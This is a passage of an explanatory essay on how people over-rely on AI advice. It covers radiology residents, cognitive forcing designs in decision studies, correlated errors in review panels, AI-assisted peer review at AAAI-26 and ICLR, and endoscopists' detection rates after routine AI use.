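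Residents mostly changed their grades in the direction the software suggested. When it reported no findings, 67 of the 79 changes were to a lower grade, and when it reported high suspicion, 63 of the 66 were to a higher one. Residents attributed 37% of their changed grades to a finding they had overlooked and 32% to trusting the AI over their own judgment. Trusting the AI in this way gives up the resident's independence, whereas a resident who looks again at an overlooked finding can still judge it for herself. Some residents may also have had better evidence than the software, because they could see three-dimensional images that it did not analyse.

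In another 325 readings, residents kept their grade and changed only their confidence, and they attributed 83% of these changes to trust in the AI. Across all readings, confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times. No group read the scans twice without the AI, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. The researchers also didn't plant any errors in the AI's output, so the study can't show how many the residents would have caught.

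### When people hold on to their first answer

Answering first can make people too attached to their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormal findings in X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This looks more like general resistance to advice than better recognition of bad advice. The extra step did not slow the work.

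Attachment to a first answer may also explain the result of a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have anchored on their own initial diagnoses, written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

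The visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its 27 participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their final accuracy stayed well below the AI's historical accuracy, which the researchers had told them. In a second experiment, other people saw the AI's output from the start. They solved 54% to 61% of the puzzles, close to the AI's 60%, while people without AI solved 25%. The two experiments used different selections of puzzles, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

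Showing the material in stages separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Accuracy rose only when the answer appeared, and confidence rose only when the explanation appeared. If everything had appeared at once, researchers might have wrongly credited the explanation with the gain in accuracy.

### Three ways to make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom weigh each of an AI's explanations and instead decide how far to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. They tested a remedy from medicine, where cognitive forcing functions such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

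In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested four replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little.

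There were three forcing designs:

- Participants made a decision without the AI, then saw its suggestion and could change their minds.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, some with a note when the AI was unsure. Some participants had no AI. Each person used two of the designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

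| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Error detection fell by 41 points when the suggestion was shown at once. The forcing designs recovered 19 of those points, so they prevented a little under half of the over-reliance, but they made no difference to average accuracy. The published figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. By the break-even rule, the ordinary display would therefore give higher average accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 79% of questions (19/24), although the five-point difference used in that calculation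 is uncertain.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people pause but gives no particular reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a delay or a button. It also excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. They were probably the least attentive participants, so the results provide little evidence on whether forcing helps people who are barely trying.

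Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary display (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but both differences could be due to chance. The results showed more clearly that, across all the designs, people who liked and trusted their system more tended to catch fewer of its errors. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily pick the one with which users catch the fewest AI mistakes.

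Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They used a short questionnaire to divide participants into a high half and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half, though the smaller rise could be chance. But both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, going from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. The evidence that forcing helped one half more therefore depends on fully correct answers, which were rare in both halves.

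With the ordinary display, the people who enjoyed thinking also over-relied on the AI more, so forcing had more over-reliance to reduce. They accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who made more mistakes of their own. Yet forcing lowered their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other half's did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking less might benefit from stricter designs and still accept them.

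*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies of partial explanations as another way to make people think. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants saw an AI's solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

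That result doesn't fit well with the idea that effort itself protects people. It fits better with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a highlighted path helped because it made errors easy to see. If a full explanation makes a mistake obvious, removing half of it only makes checking harder. Withholding information is more promising when the full explanation would persuade people instead of helping them check.

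Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, suggests comparing more elaborate designs with an instruction to stop and think. Part of the benefit researchers attribute to a new explanation may come from the interruption. For instance, two-sided arguments may have slowed people down in the experiment on illegal posts, and a third group with a plain delay would have shown how much the extra time alone helped. She also expects interruptions to help less when people are already thinking carefully but start from mistaken beliefs. Sánchez raises a similar doubt about medicine, where missing knowledge causes about as many diagnostic failures as bias does, and measures aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results.

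### Is forced effort paternalistic, and does it last?

A radiologist with 20 years' experience may object that a rule like this treats her as a student. She has chosen how to use the software, and the hospital now makes her work harder for the good of her own thinking. Another objection to the waiting screen is that it misled people, because the simulated AI had no image to process.

The best reply is that the rule protects someone other than the reviewer. A patient or developer who relies on a second opinion has an interest in its being independent of the first, and few people would call it paternalistic to have two radiologists read a scan independently. This is a reason to record a first judgment, but it doesn't excuse a false message. A hospital can openly explain a delay, or it can use a button, which restricts the reviewer least and did no detectably worse in the experiment by Buçinca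 and colleagues.

The effect might also wear off. Someone who reads a hundred scans a day could spend each 30-second wait on email, or enter an arbitrary grade just to see the program's. The participants choosing ingredients worked for about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether this would happen. A recorded answer has an advantage over a delay because a supervisor can check it. If first answers become faster and less accurate over the months, reviewers have stopped taking them seriously. Withholding the AI's answer on a few random cases would give reviewers a reason to keep trying, since any first answer might be the one used.

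Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most demanding designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to help, chosen partly by the AI's uncertainty. This would save effort and irritation, but it has the same weakness as deferral by a confidence threshold. Reviewers would think least about the AI's confident errors, unless the system also chose some confident cases at random.

### How shared advice shrinks a panel

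Many evaluations use several reviewers so that one person's mistake does not decide the result. Suppose n reviewers score a paper, and the errors in their scores are equally large on average and correlate with one another at r. If each error has variance σ², the error of the average score has variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With m reviewers whose errors were unrelated, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

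m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Three reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 3/2 = 1.5 independent reviewers, and five are equivalent to 1.67. A panel with that correlation is never equivalent to more than two, however many reviewers it has. The formula applies to averaged scores. Correlated errors also reduce the value of majority votes, but by a different amount.

Showing every reviewer the same AI output makes their errors more correlated, even if each reviewer uses it sensibly. Suppose the AI is as accurate as each reviewer and all their errors are unrelated. A reviewer working alone should then give the AI's score the same weight as her own, which halves the variance of her error. But if everyone on a panel does this, half of each person's score comes from the same source, and their errors correlate at 0.5.

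The table gives the variance of the error in the final score, where a single unaided reviewer has a variance of 1.

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Each reviewer gives the AI half the weight | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reviewers score alone, and the chair adds the AI's score once | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

AI advice that halves a lone reviewer's error variance doesn't help a panel of three and makes a panel of five less accurate, because the panel counts the AI's opinion several times, through each member who saw it. If the members record their scores before anyone sees the AI's, the chair can count the AI's score once, and it helps as much as one extra reviewer would.

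Panel members also have to score before they hear one another, because the first to speak can have the same effect. Weighting votes by confidence, which changed little after debates, doesn't fix this either, because shared advice can make all the members more confident at once.

DeepMind's raters provide slight evidence of this loss, since majority voting helped them less when they had all seen the AI's reasoning and verdict.

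### AI reviews at a scientific conference

Peer review is a panel process, and conferences have begun to add AI to it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that sent 22,977 papers to full review. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. The senior members who decided on the papers could read it alongside the human reviews.

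Leaving out the score removes the easiest thing to copy, though readers can still infer a verdict from a long list of weaknesses. The organisers surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses about AI and human reviews. Of the committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

This is evidence of what reviewers believe about themselves. People often fail to notice that an earlier opinion has influenced them, and the respondents had chosen to take part in the survey. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to reveal a change in scores or decisions. A conference could measure the influence by giving AI reviews to a random half of its papers, or by recording each reviewer's score before and after she sees the AI's comments.

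The respondents' other answers suggest why this matters. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In a separate test, the researchers planted 783 errors in copies of published papers, and the AI system found 64%. If reviewers search less carefully for the rest because the AI's list looks thorough, they could miss errors they would have found alone, though the pilot did not test this.

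Baumann and colleagues studied AI-written reviews for another conference, ICLR. An automatic detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, so some panels there already contain more than one undisclosed AI review. In a simulation, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If 0.49 were the correlation between their errors, three AI reviews would be worth about one and a half independent ones.

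But scores can also correlate because some papers are better than others, so 0.49 does not measure shared error. The review texts give some further support. AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, especially in the sections on weaknesses and questions. One AI system used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. A chair therefore learns less from three such reviews than from three independent ones.

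### Feedback after the review

In 2025, ICLR tried a more cautious order, in which reviewers submitted their reviews before an AI tool checked them for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the tool's suggestions, and the reviewer was free to ignore them. Most of the feedback concerned how reviewers had expressed their opinions, but a comment about a possible misunderstanding could still push a reviewer towards the AI's reading of the paper.

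Thakkar and colleagues studied the tool in a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, add that the revised reviews were clearer and more informative. Unlike the AAAI survey, the trial measured behaviour, but it mostly measured changes to the text, and a reviewer can add an example or soften a sentence without changing their judgement of the paper.

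Chen and colleagues also surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had used the tool and interviewed nine of them. Of those surveyed, 78% said they had considered revising their review and 57% said they had done so, about twice the rate in the trial. The respondents were volunteers, probably more interested in the tool than most reviewers, and some may have remembered edits they only intended to make. Whatever the cause, the gap shows that self-reports can be a poor substitute for records of revisions.

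Most of the revisions that reviewers described added detail or made a comment clearer. One reviewer reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to edit. Reviewers generally welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. They did not report feeling less responsible for their reviews. If these accounts are accurate, feedback at this stage improves the writing and leaves the judgment largely unchanged. This protects reviewers' independence, but mistaken judgments are likely to go uncorrected.

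### Humans and AI checking each other

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that no reviewer should both criticise a paper and decide how much that criticism counts. Its example uses two separate tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score, and human supervisors note what they agree with, what they dispute and what is missing before they form their own judgment. In the other, human reviewers write the critiques, and an AI assigns the score that best matches each one and checks whether the evidence supports it. The tracks do not share work in progress, and a chair makes the final decision.

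When the human writes first, the critique stays independent, but a minor complaint may lead to a harsh score, which the AI can point out. When the AI writes first, supervisors start from its critique and may never think of a flaw the AI did not mention. Asking them to list what the AI omitted helps only if they read the paper.

Wang and colleagues tried the process on one borderline paper, with four existing reviews, four human supervisors, one chair and an OpenAI model. All four supervisors said that checking the AI's critique was easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two are reported to have consulted the paper itself, and skipping it would make supervision easier. The AI found places where reviewers' scores did not match their reasons. The chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder. A trial on one paper can show that the steps are workable, but not whether they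 lead to better or more independent decisions.

### Detection without AI after routine use

Every order in which the human judges first assumes she can still judge well alone. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that reliance on AI would gradually weaken reviewers' skills. The most direct evidence of this kind of decline comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

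In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened when doctors who had become used to such software worked without it. Their study, which Sánchez summarises, covered four Polish centres and 19 experienced endoscopists. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
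|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

After the software arrived, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After statistical adjustment, the odds of detection were still about 31% lower.

The study was a before-and-after comparison, so the software may not have caused the decline. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or a seasonal change or longer trend could have caused it. Comparing the same months at centres that had never introduced the software would help separate these explanations. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts.

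Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a mark, and so searched less actively when none could appear. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas a lost ability to recognise subtle growths would require retraining. Following the same doctors for longer without AI would help tell the two apart.

A hospital that always uses the software might accept some decline, since the gain with it in the randomised trial was larger than this loss. But the decline would matter whenever the software failed or missed something. Endoscopists can't easily record a judgment first, because the software's marks appear during the examination. Their hospital could instead schedule regular sessions without the software and monitor their detection rates. For scans, court files and papers, recording a first judgment already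 gives reviewers practice at working without AI, and the accuracy of those judgments over time would show whether they can still do the work alone.
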